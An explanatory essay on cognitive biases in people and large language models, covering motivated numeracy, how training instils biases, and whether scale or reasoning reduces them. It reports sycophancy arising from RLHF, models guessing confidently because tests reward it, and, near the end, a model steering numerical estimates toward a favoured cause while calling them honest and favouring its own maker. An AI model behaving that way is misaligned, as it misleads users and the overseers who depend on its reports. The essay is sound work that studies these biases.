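*Overemphasized "g"* therefore argues that researchers should show that their measures of bias are reliable and correlate with one another before claiming that rationality is separate from intelligence. According to *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, even the questions psychologists use to test for a single bias are not interchangeable. Stanovich and West reply that correcting for reliability and range still leaves plenty of room for intelligent people to reason badly. Several of the myside correlations were also exactly zero, and neither low reliability nor restricted range would reduce a sizeable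 correlation that far.

Burgoyne and colleagues dealt with both problems more directly. They tested 331 people with a wide range of ability on the four-card task, the conjunction effect and two tests of base-rate neglect. They then estimated latent variables rather than using the raw scores. A latent variable is what several tests have in common once the errors peculiar to each are removed. The latent variables for rationality and general intelligence correlated at 0.54, well above the 0.20 to 0.35 that Stanovich and West reported.

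The other tests suggest why. Some measured attention control, the ability to follow a goal when an automatic response gets in the way. In one, a light flickers on one side of a screen and people have to look at the other side. Attention control is very close to the skill needed to override a tempting answer. It explained part of the link between rationality and the ability to solve new problems, and all of the link between rationality and working memory. But a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only 29 per cent of the variation between people. Only some of the rationality tests had a common factor, and none of them measured myside bias.

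A recent twin study went further and found that cognitive ability explained nearly all of the differences in measured irrationality. How much this tells us depends on which errors count as irrational. Puzzles with one correct answer are fairly similar to an intelligence test, except that they include a tempting wrong answer, while a debate about abortion is not much like either.

In *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (2025), Chris Dawson of the University of Bath compared how likely people over 50 in England thought they were to reach a certain age with the figures in official life tables. People in the bottom 2.5 per cent for intelligence made errors more than twice as large as those of people in the top 2.5 per cent. The study avoids the problem of sampling only students, and it measures a belief that affects decisions about saving and retirement. But large errors can come from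 noise or ignorance as well as bias.

So intelligence does have some relation to bias. More intelligent people are better at problems with a calculable answer, especially when they have a cue that their first thought might be wrong. There is much weaker evidence that they are better at judging arguments about their own convictions.

### Do people use mathematical skill to defend their politics?

Some psychologists have argued that ability can make political bias worse. On this view, people want to agree with their own side, and those who reason well are better at finding ways to do so. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his collaborators tested this in an experiment that became famous. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, showed people the results of an imaginary study of a skin cream, in a table like this one. (The numbers here are made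 up.)

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 200 | 70 |
| Did not use the cream | 100 | 20 |

Only 74 per cent of the people who used the cream improved (200 out of 270), compared with 83 per cent of those who did not use it (100 out of 120), so the cream made things worse. It seems to work because 200 is by far the largest number. To get the right answer, people have to realise that they need proportions, divide each number by the total for its row, and compare the results.

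Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about crime in cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The experimenters swapped the labels for some participants, so the correct answer was sometimes that the ban reduced crime and sometimes that it increased crime. Everyone also took a test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers.

More numerate people did better on the skin cream problem, but on the gun ban problem they did better only when the correct answer suited their politics. The gap between liberals and conservatives was therefore widest among the most numerate. One explanation is that people accept a tempting wrong answer if they like it, and do the arithmetic only if they don't.

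Even if this result is right, more numerate people may have been no worse than others at reading unwelcome tables. Suppose less numerate people read 35 per cent of welcome tables correctly and 30 per cent of unwelcome ones, while more numerate people read 65 per cent and 30 per cent correctly. The gap grows from 5 points to 35, but only because the more numerate group does better on the welcome tables.

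Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the wider gap. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list one independent success (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results. They count a preregistered replication by Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) as mixed, while *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* counts it as a failure. Kahan and Ellen Peters objected that some of the failed attempts used small samples that did not represent the American public.

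Stagnaro and colleagues designed their own experiment to meet this objection. They recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, about twice as many as in the original study, and checked beforehand with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. Each participant saw a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. The analysis, in simplified form, was

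chance of a correct answer = a + b × numeracy + c × welcome + d × (numeracy × welcome),

where "welcome" is 1 if the correct answer suits the person's politics and 0 if it doesn't. If numerate people use their skill mainly to defend their own side, d should be clearly above zero.

Its estimated value was 0.002, which is practically zero. More numerate people were more accurate whether the answer was welcome or not, and by almost the same amount (0.111 and 0.110). On gun control, the topic of the original experiment, a welcome answer raised accuracy by 19 percentage points among people below the median in numeracy and by only 2 points among those above it. This is the opposite of the original pattern, though chance could explain the difference between the two groups. Only the tax question showed a pattern like the original one, and it was not statistically significant either.

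Political bias itself did replicate. Across all five topics, people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly if the answer suited their politics, and numeracy did not change this advantage. Klaczynski had found much the same when he asked people to evaluate flawed experiments. More able people reasoned better about both sides but were no more even-handed.

Some evidence still supports a version of Kahan's idea. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, asked 1,000 adults to interpret similar data. Numerate people showed no extra bias when grouped by political identity, but they did when grouped by their earlier attitude to the issue. That bias might be caution about surprising evidence, as with the doctor and the vaccine, rather than loyalty to a party.

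Making the answer easier to see can also reduce bias. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, gave British participants a table about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism. Written instructions on how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially.

A mind that always read such tables correctly would get even the unwelcome answers right, so in that narrow sense enough intelligence would remove this bias. But the tables have an answer that anyone can calculate, whereas knowing exactly how dangerous a car is does not settle how much danger justifies a ban. A very able mind could still tolerate less danger from foreign cars than from its own country's.

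## How AI systems acquire biases without evolving

Large language models did not evolve, but they show anchoring, framing effects and many other biases that psychologists first found in people. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) traces these biases to human-written training text, the design of the network, and later training on the judgements of human raters.

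Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model is given a vast amount of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The model therefore learns to imitate whatever is common in the text. If the characters in most stories finish a bad meal because they have paid for it, the model will most likely continue a new story with a character who does the same, which is an example of the sunk cost fallacy.

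Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of examples, each pairing an instruction with a good answer. This turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions, and it can pass on the habits of whoever wrote the answers.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two answers human raters would choose, or from a program that checks the answers, for instance by running the model's code against a set of tests. Training therefore reinforces any answer that raters like or that passes the check, even if it is flattery or a lucky guess.

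### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. They used two pretrained models with published training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Developers had previously fine-tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations with an assistant, and T5 on Flan, which contains more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each model on each dataset separately. Models fine-tuned on the same dataset should have similar biases if fine-tuning causes them, while versions of the same pretrained model should have similar biases if pretraining does.

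Chance also affects training. A random seed sets the order of the examples and the starting values of some parameters, so two runs on the same data can produce slightly different models. Itzhak and colleagues therefore ran each of the four combinations with three different seeds.

They measured 32 biases by comparing answers to matched prompts. To test anchoring, one prompt asks how much to allocate for some purpose, and the other first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74 per cent. The difference between the answers gives a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means no systematic bias. Individual scores varied somewhat with the seed, but averages over the three seeds largely preserved each model's pattern of biases.

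To compare models on all 32 scores at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as the coordinates of a point and measured the distances between points. Versions of the same pretrained model were on average 1.18 apart, about 11 per cent closer than versions of different pretrained models, which were 1.33 apart. Sharing fine-tuning data made less difference: models that shared it were 1.24 apart, only about 4 per cent closer than the 1.28 between models that did not. The same pattern appeared in versions of two other models, Llama 2 and Mistral, that other developers had fine-tuned. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases.

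Pretraining mattered more than fine-tuning data, but 11 per cent is a modest difference, and versions of the same model still varied a lot. Before fine-tuning, the models showed hardly any bias on some tests. On one measure of belief bias, fine-tuning moved OLMo's score from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5's from −0.03 to 0.50. After the swap, most versions of OLMo still scored below zero and most versions of T5 above it. Pretraining seems to have set the direction of a bias that appeared only with fine-tuning, a weaker claim that the evidence supports more firmly.

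OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as pretraining text, so the experiment cannot show that human errors in the text caused the models' biases. The experiment also did not include reinforcement learning, which most models now undergo.

### Imitating research on bias

The text that models learn from includes a great deal of research on human bias. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested whether a model would copy a bias from a paper that explicitly describes it as one. They chose loss aversion, which researchers measure with a number λ, the weight of a loss relative to a gain of the same size. On this simple account, a person accepts an even chance of winning 6 dollars or losing x dollars when

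6 > λ × x.

Researchers disagree about how large λ is in people. Brown and colleagues put it at 1.96 in a review of 150 studies, and Walasek, Mullett and Stewart at 1.31 in a review of 17. Yechiam and Zeif reanalysed Brown's data and, for lotteries with gains and losses of equal size in no particular order, found a λ of only 1.07, not significantly different from no loss aversion. By these three estimates, people with 6 dollars to win would risk losing at most about 3.06, 4.58 and 5.61 dollars, respectively.

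The dispute is partly about whether experiments create the effect they measure. Suppose an experiment offers gains of up to 20 dollars but losses of only up to 10. A 10-dollar loss is then the worst outcome, while a 10-dollar gain is average, and participants who respond to these rankings will look loss averse. Equal ranges for gains and losses avoid this problem, which is a reason to take the lowest estimate seriously. But that estimate comes from the narrowest selection of lotteries, and Yechiam has a stake in it as a co-author.

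Yechiam and Tarabeih gave the abstract of one of the three papers to GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, and to Qwen 2.5, an open model, and asked whether the model would accept various coin-toss bets. GPT-4o's choices implied a λ of 1.79 after the abstract that reported 1.96, 1.04 after the one that reported 1.07, and 1.09 with no abstract. Both models accepted an intermediate number of bets after the abstract that reported 1.31. Loss aversion therefore rose with the published estimate, though not in strict proportion, and Qwen's λ rose only from 1.05 to 1.17.

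However, the prompt told the models to answer using "only" the information provided. A model that followed this instruction could use only a report of how people choose, so copying those people was arguably the right response.

Another of their experiments is more convincing because its prompt, as described, has no such instruction. Yechiam and Tarabeih described an invented study in which people were either loss averse or gain seeking, and then offered the models the same bets. Qwen's λ was 1.74 after the loss-averse version and about 0.93 after the gain-seeking one. GPT-4o shifted in the same direction, but less. Changing the invented study's sample size from 10,583 participants to 43 made almost no difference, so the models gave small samples too much weight, as the psychologists in Tversky and Kahneman's study did.

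Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers about bias can become self-fulfilling prophecies. That may be true when a paper is included in a prompt, but these experiments did not test the effect of training a model on such papers. GPT-4o's training text presumably included many reports that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. Yet without a paper in its prompt, the model weighed losses only 9 per cent more heavily than gains.

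### Why the order of the options matters

Some biases would arise even if the training text contained no human errors. Most large language models are transformers, networks that process text in layers. In each layer, every token's representation becomes a weighted mixture of representations from the layer before. A rule called the causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so that during pretraining the model can't see the token it is learning to predict. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, show that this rule biases the model towards the beginning of a text.

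Take three tokens, and let each give equal weight to every token it can draw on. After one layer, the third token is an equal mixture of all three. But the second token is now half made of the first, and the first is still entirely itself. When the next layer mixes these mixtures, the first token's share of the third becomes

1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 11/18, or 61 per cent.

After a third layer, the first word's share is 79 per cent. Wu and colleagues prove that in a simplified transformer this share approaches 100 per cent as the number of layers grows, whatever the words mean. Real models also encode each word's position in ways that favour nearby words, which partly offsets the effect.

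Wu and colleagues then trained small networks to find an answer that was equally likely to be anywhere in a sequence. The networks still did better when the answer came early, and adding layers strengthened this bias. Training data can add other biases. In these experiments, networks neglected the middle of a sequence only when the answers in training had always been at one end or the other.

The order of answers matters in practice because developers often use language models to judge which of two answers is better. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the two answers and counted how many verdicts changed. They then subtracted the share that changed when they sent the same prompt again, so that noise would not count as bias. After this correction, swapping changed 37% and 21% of verdicts for two judges from 2024, but at most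 6% for five judges from 2026.

Order bias is still present in typed decision models, a new kind of judge that gives a probability for each option without writing any text. All eight that Lukassen and colleagues tested had it, although every prompt told them to ignore the order. Perplexity and Cloudflare each made one of the eight from Qwen3.8-27B, which was also among the five recent judges. When a prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, Qwen changed 6 verdicts in a hundred beyond chance, while the two models made from it changed 26 and 27. Further training may have added this bias toward the majority view, which would mean that pretraining doesn't settle everything. But the newer models also give no explanation before their verdict, which could contribute to the difference.

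A user can remove the effect of order without retraining the model by asking twice, with the answers swapped the second time. If an answer gets a probability of p + b when it comes first and p − b when it comes second, the average is p. The bias cancels out, as the true time did when Bessel compared two observers.

### Tests that reward guessing

The closest parallel to natural selection is a bias that a model learns because biased answers score well. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes one example, in which models confidently state falsehoods instead of admitting that they do not know.

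Part of the explanation is ignorance. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it has barely seen. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the text is true. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

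The model could have answered "I don't know", but most tests discourage this by giving it no points, the same as a wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point. Suppose two models take a 100-question test and both can reliably answer 60 of the questions. One answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 10 of the 40 right, and scores 70. Developers who choose between the models by score will pick the second, even though it also made 30 false statements.

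Kalai and colleagues propose to tell the model how confident it should be before it answers, and to deduct points for mistakes accordingly. If t is the required confidence, each wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns an average of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, each mistake loses 3 points. The cautious model still scores 60, and the guesser falls to 70 − 90 = −20.

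This is the same threshold formula as for the snake, with points in place of injuries. When a wrong answer loses no points, the threshold is zero and any guess is better than none. Of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

McKay and Efferson's distinction between biased behaviour and biased belief also applies here. A model can guess even when its estimate of its chances is accurate, just as the participants in Zurich could guess red while believing that blue was more likely. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that activity inside a model helps predict whether its answer is correct, so the model may already contain some of the information it would need for an honest "I don't know". But their argument rests on the mathematics of scoring, and they did not retrain a model under the new rule to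 see whether it would guess less.

Human raters may add to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models inherit this preference.

### Ratings that reward agreement

Raters were also more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, according to work by Sharma and colleagues summarised in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). Researchers use the term sycophancy for the resulting tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering.

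Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how training turns the raters' preference into the model's behaviour. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by a weight w, which increases with the answer's reward, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The share of answers that agree with a user's false belief changes by

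(covariance of agreement and w) / (average w).

The covariance is positive if agreeing answers tend to have higher weights. Suppose that a model initially agrees with a false belief 40 per cent of the time. If agreeing answers have a weight of 3 and corrections a weight of 2, its new rate of agreement is

(0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2) = 1.2 / 2.4, or 50 per cent.

Biologists use the same equation, with the number of offspring in place of w. The geneticist George Price published it in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Both processes require some initial variation, so if a model never produced answers agreeing with a particular falsehood before this stage, the training would have no such answers to reinforce.

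Shapira and colleagues also tested a range of models and data sets. They found that rewards often favoured agreement over correction, and that this shifted the models' behaviour in every configuration they considered. Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic.

Using a program to check answers, for example by testing code or verifying a proof, avoids this problem because the program gives no credit for pleasing the user. But many questions have no such check, and a check that marks answers only as right or wrong again rewards guessing.

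### Where the comparison with evolution fails

Natural selection needs a population whose members vary and leave different numbers of offspring. Training usually adjusts a single model. The training program calculates which small change to each parameter would improve the score, so training does not depend on useful mutations appearing. Price's equation describes the outcome in both cases but does not explain how the variation arises.

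The comparison also covers only biases that a score rewards. A model can copy a bias from its training text even if the bias never improved its score, much as a child picks up a regional accent. The preference for early tokens is a side effect of a mask that serves another purpose. These biases can be explained without showing that they were ever useful to the model, whereas an evolutionary explanation of a human bias requires showing that it was once useful. So an artificial mind that never evolved could still be biased.

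Even when a score rewards a bias, the penalties can be unlike any in nature. An animal that fled needlessly from the wind still used some energy, but a test can deduct nothing for wrong answers.

People also choose what to reward in AI systems, and they can change those rewards. They cannot change the dangers, such as snakes, that shaped our ancestors' biases. Test designers can start deducting points for mistakes, and developers can penalise agreement in the next round of training. But they have to notice the bias first, and the raters best placed to notice flattery preferred it.

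## Whether larger models and longer reasoning reduce bias

Pearce assumes that growing intelligence corrects biases further. Researchers can help test this assumption by giving the same bias tests to the several generations of language models released since 2023. Developers can make a model more capable by making it larger, with more parameters and more training text, or by having it spend longer on each problem. Reasoning models do the latter by writing out intermediate steps before they answer.

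### Measuring a bias in a model

Researchers usually compare prompts that differ only in an irrelevant feature, as Itzhak and colleagues did. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), for example, keeps the scenario and the decision the same and changes only the sentence describing the probabilities. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so researchers usually ask each version several times and compare the averages.

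Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, turns the difference into a score. The model chooses from n numbered options. Let μ_C be its average choice in the control version and μ_T its average choice once the irrelevant feature is added. Then

s = k × (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1),

where k is 1 or −1, whichever makes s positive when the model errs in the same direction as people. Suppose a model has to set a budget on an 11-point scale and picks option 5 on average. If a large irrelevant number in the prompt raises the average to 7, then s = (7 − 5)/10 = 0.2.

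A negative score means that the model moved the opposite way from people. This is also a bias, but a test for only the human error would miss it. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), researchers asked models to find security flaws in code after a hint that it was safe or vulnerable. Six models leaned towards the hint, but the GPT model leaned away from it and detected fewer of the real flaws after a hint that the code was vulnerable.

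### Better beliefs, more human preferences

Bini and colleagues gave twelve models 16 questions from classic experiments on people, and asked each question 100 times. Ten were about beliefs, such as how to estimate a probability from evidence, and six were about preferences, including the two gambles with the same payoffs. An answer counted as rational if it met the norm for its kind of question, and as human-like if it matched the usual human error.

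The models came from four families, each with an older model, a newer small one and a newer large one. Gemini showed the clearest improvement on beliefs, but Claude's answers on preferences got worse.

| Questions with mostly this kind of answer | Older model | Newer, small | Newer, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini: rational answers on beliefs, out of 10 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Claude: human-like answers on preferences, out of 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

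The Gemini models are 1.0 Pro, 1.5 Flash and 1.5 Pro, and the Claude models are Claude 2, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus. Across all four families, newer and larger models gave significantly more rational answers about beliefs but significantly fewer rational answers about preferences.

A forecasting task gave a similar result on beliefs. Six of the models saw charts of a quantity that changes according to

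x_t = ρ × x_(t−1) + random noise,

where ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of today's value carries over to tomorrow. If ρ is 0.4 and today's value is 50, the best forecast for tomorrow is 20. People usually forecast as if ρ were higher than it is, and so did the three smaller models. The three larger models were nearly right about the next value, but they made the human error when they had to forecast five steps ahead. Telling them what kind of process produced the numbers made their next-step forecasts worse.

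Bini and colleagues suggest that larger models have enough data and computing power to work out the statistics, while training on human ratings makes them reflect human preferences. They did not test either explanation. All the models date from 2023 and 2024, and comparing one older and one smaller model per family cannot separate the effect of size from the effects of other changes. The questions are also well known, so they may have been in the training data along with the correct answers.

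Still, the division between belief questions and preferences makes sense, because a model can calculate the answer to a belief question, whereas preferences only have to be consistent with one another. The problems on which intelligence helps people most also have calculable answers.

### Size helps with some biases and not others

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models on eight biases and collected more than 2.8 million answers. Psychologists helped write 220 scenarios, and a program varied the names and numbers in them. Averaged across the eight biases, the share of biased answers ranged from 17.8 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3 per cent for the smallest version of Qwen2.5.

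Qwen2.5 is useful here because its developer released it in seven sizes. The table shows the percentage of biased answers for four of them, with size in billions of parameters.

| Size | Availability | Anchoring | Framing | Representativeness | All eight biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 | 44 | 70 | 57 | 57 |
| 7 | 20 | 42 | 64 | 53 | 39 |
| 32 | 5 | 28 | 40 | 60 | 31 |
| 72 | 2 | 24 | 44 | 60 | 31 |

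Availability bias almost disappeared as the models grew, but representativeness bias did not decrease. Average bias stopped falling at 32 billion parameters, and Knipper and colleagues found a similar levelling off among the other models.

Some of these "biased" answers are debatable, though. One example offers a choice between 100 coins for certain and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of winning 200 coins and a 20 per cent chance of losing 50. The gamble pays 150 coins on average, so the test counts the safe choice as biased. But a cautious person can choose the safe option without being inconsistent. A model that always maximises the average payoff would look less biased on this test only because it is less cautious.

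Knipper and colleagues report that reasoning models did better on framing, with no comparable gain on other biases, but their results are slightly more favourable to reasoning than that. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, gave fewer biased answers on all eight biases than the ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size, averaging 20 per cent compared with 31. However, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did no better on average than the ordinary Llama 3.3 of that size. The models in each pair also differ in training, so neither comparison isolates the effect of longer reasoning.

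### More reasoning on the same vignettes

Kraishan tested that effect more directly. If a model's written reasoning works like the slow thinking people use to override a tempting first answer, a model that reasons more should be less biased.

The experiment used 30 short scenarios about managers' decisions, five for each of six biases, from a benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. Kraishan tested seven models from four families, chosen so that each reasoning model had a counterpart that answered without reasoning. For GPT-5.1, the counterpart was the same model with reasoning switched off. Kraishan limited reasoning to 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens and made 12,350 calls to the models in total.

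The reasoning models were no less biased than their counterparts without reasoning. The average size of the shift, ignoring its direction, was 0.031 higher with reasoning, a difference that chance could easily explain (95 per cent confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074). The typical shift without reasoning was about 0.25, so the interval makes a large reduction unlikely on these scenarios. No model's shift reliably shrank as the model used more tokens.

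The direction of the shifts was less expected. Only anchoring went the human way.

| Bias | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing choice) | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
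| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 |

Anchoring was positive in all seven models. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation were negative in all seven. After a correction for running six tests, only the results for anchoring and framing were statistically significant. With five scenarios per bias, one unusual scenario can change the average a lot, and results for the five loss aversion scenarios varied so much that the interval covers almost the whole range from −1 to 0.

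Kraishan suggests that training may have pushed the models past neutrality. He also points out that on the loss aversion items, a chooser maximising expected payoff would shift in the same direction as the models. The method assumes that the two versions of a scenario call for the same answer, so if a rational chooser would also shift, the score counts some good reasoning as bias. The loss aversion items account for at least a third of the average size of the shift, so this could also affect the main result.

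The models also reasoned much less than the limits allowed. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 tokens under the highest limit, or roughly a page of text. GPT-5.1 used about 118 tokens, whatever the limit. DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 averaged about 1,300 to 1,600 tokens at all three positive settings, regardless of the limit. The experiment therefore tested short reasoning, mostly over a narrow range, and a model that reasoned for an hour about one decision might behave differently. Haiku is also the smallest model in its family, and by October 2026 none of the seven models tested was among the strongest available.

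*BiasTrace* (2026), however, reports that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave fewer biased answers on tests of social stereotypes at medium reasoning effort than at low effort. The model averaged only 86 tokens of reasoning at medium effort and often wrote none at low effort. Some reasoning may therefore greatly reduce stereotyping even if it doesn't reduce anchoring.

### Problems with a right answer

More capable models are generally harder to mislead when a question has a right answer. In *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, researchers added misleading cues to medical exam questions. GPT-4, the most accurate model tested, lost 5.1 per cent in accuracy on average, while Llama 2 lost 20.1 per cent. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports that Imannezhad and colleagues found GPT-5 broke the rule behind the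 Linda problem in 18.8 per cent of judgements, compared with 58.5 per cent for people.

Jahara, Dredze and Levy (2025), in *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles*, tested models on puzzles whose clues fully determine the answer, such as which person is the nurse and which is the doctor. Each puzzle had one version whose solution fits gender stereotypes and another, with the same logical structure, whose solution contradicts them. Models solved the stereotypical versions more accurately. Greater capability can remove this bias by removing the errors, because a model that solved every puzzle would show no gap between the two versions.

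However, *FramingQA* (2026), which tested nine models on questions about law, medicine, finance and robotics, found that a model could have high average accuracy but almost no robustness to changes in how a question was framed. For example, a model that answers nine out of ten wordings of every question correctly scores 90 per cent, even though it gets no question right in all ten wordings, and someone who asks each question only once would not see the inconsistency.

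For many judgements no such score exists. If a manager asks how much of a budget to spend on advertising, several answers may be reasonable, and a model can give a reasonable one every time even if an irrelevant number in the prompt moves it up or down. We can detect this bias only by comparing the answers to two prompts that differ in that number. Progress on mathematics or coding tests therefore does not show whether the model has become less biased about budgets.

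### Anchoring in the stronger models of 2026

Anchoring is the bias tested most on recent models, and the results conflict. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* cites two groups that found less anchoring in reasoning models, one of them in price negotiations. Lou and Sun, however, found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when the models reasoned step by step or were told to ignore the anchor number.

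Stronger models did worse in two other tests. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), models counted the errors in a passage after a prompt suggested a number. When that number was too low, GPT-5.4 had an anchoring index of 1.93, compared with 0.75 for the older GPT-4o, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 1.07, compared with 0.46 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Two Gemini models stayed below 0.2, so capable models do not always anchor strongly.

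*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) covers newer models that could look things up. On its anchoring measure, where zero means no effect, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 45.5 and Luna, a smaller model in the same family, scored 33.0. Claude Opus 5 scored 26.0, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 21.3, and Claude Fable 5 scored 9.6. The difference between Opus and Haiku could be chance, but Opus, the larger model, showed no sign of being less anchored. Every model with a sunk-cost result, including Opus 5, showed that bias in the human direction, whereas Kraishan's models leaned the other way on escalation of commitment, a closely related bias. The result for a bias evidently depends a good deal on the task.

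Nobody seems to have published a test of the classic biases on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in September 2026. These models may show less bias than their predecessors, but the predecessors' results are too mixed to support a prediction.

### Reasoning towards a favoured answer

Longer reasoning can also give a model more opportunities to reach an answer it favours. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that, because of a bet, money would go to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold and to a bad one otherwise. A second version swapped the causes. Both versions asked for the most accurate estimate.

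The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so about half of its answers should fall on each side. If p is the share that led to the good donation,

bias = 2 × (p − 0.5).

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, meaning that about 90 per cent of their estimates favoured the good cause. GPT-5.6 had a bias of 0.16, with 58 per cent of its estimates favouring the good cause. Betley and colleagues warn against ranking the models on this basis, because a model with no preference between the causes would also look unbiased.

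In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to estimate fewer than 40 million giraffe spots for the good donation to be made. Its estimate fell from 54 million to 52.6, 48 and then 41 million as it revised the number of spots per giraffe, and its final answer was 36 million. Its reasoning repeatedly described the estimates as honest, so a reader who trusted those descriptions would think the bet had made no difference.

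This closely resembles myside bias in intelligent people, who can find more arguments without becoming more even-handed. But more reasoning helped somewhat. Claude models were less biased at higher reasoning settings, and within most models, longer reasoning went with less bias. The second finding is weak evidence, because a model tends to keep working when its first estimate favours the bad cause and to stop early when it favours the good one. Long reasoning would then go with estimates less favourable to the good cause even if length had no effect. The comparison between reasoning settings is more convincing because the experimenters chose the settings.

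Another of their tests comes closer to Pearce's concern with self-partiality. A user asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years, and mentions that they may invest in a particular AI company. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, their maker, than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. A model could have taken the question to be about that company's prospects. But Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still favoured Anthropic in a similar test, where the company was only tagged in a post about whether anyone would reach human-level AI with language models.

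### Moral choices

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with 285 people from a representative American sample on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In dilemmas where acting would do some harm but prevent more, the models usually recommended doing nothing, and did so more often than the people. Psychologists call this preference for inaction "omission bias".

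A second study, with 490 people, found the omission bias again. It also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" whatever the question, a bias that people did not show. Suppose a woman asks whether she should tell her brother that his business partner is cheating him, and another in the same position asks whether she should keep it from him. A model that answers "no" to both has told the first to stay silent and the second to speak. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models also showed both biases in more natural situations.

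It is debatable whether omission bias is an error, because many people believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, argue that anyone who corrects such a bias must first choose a norm, so a corrected model is not neutral. They are right about omission bias, but their argument is much weaker for the bias towards "no", because no serious moral theory makes the right action depend on which way round a question is phrased.

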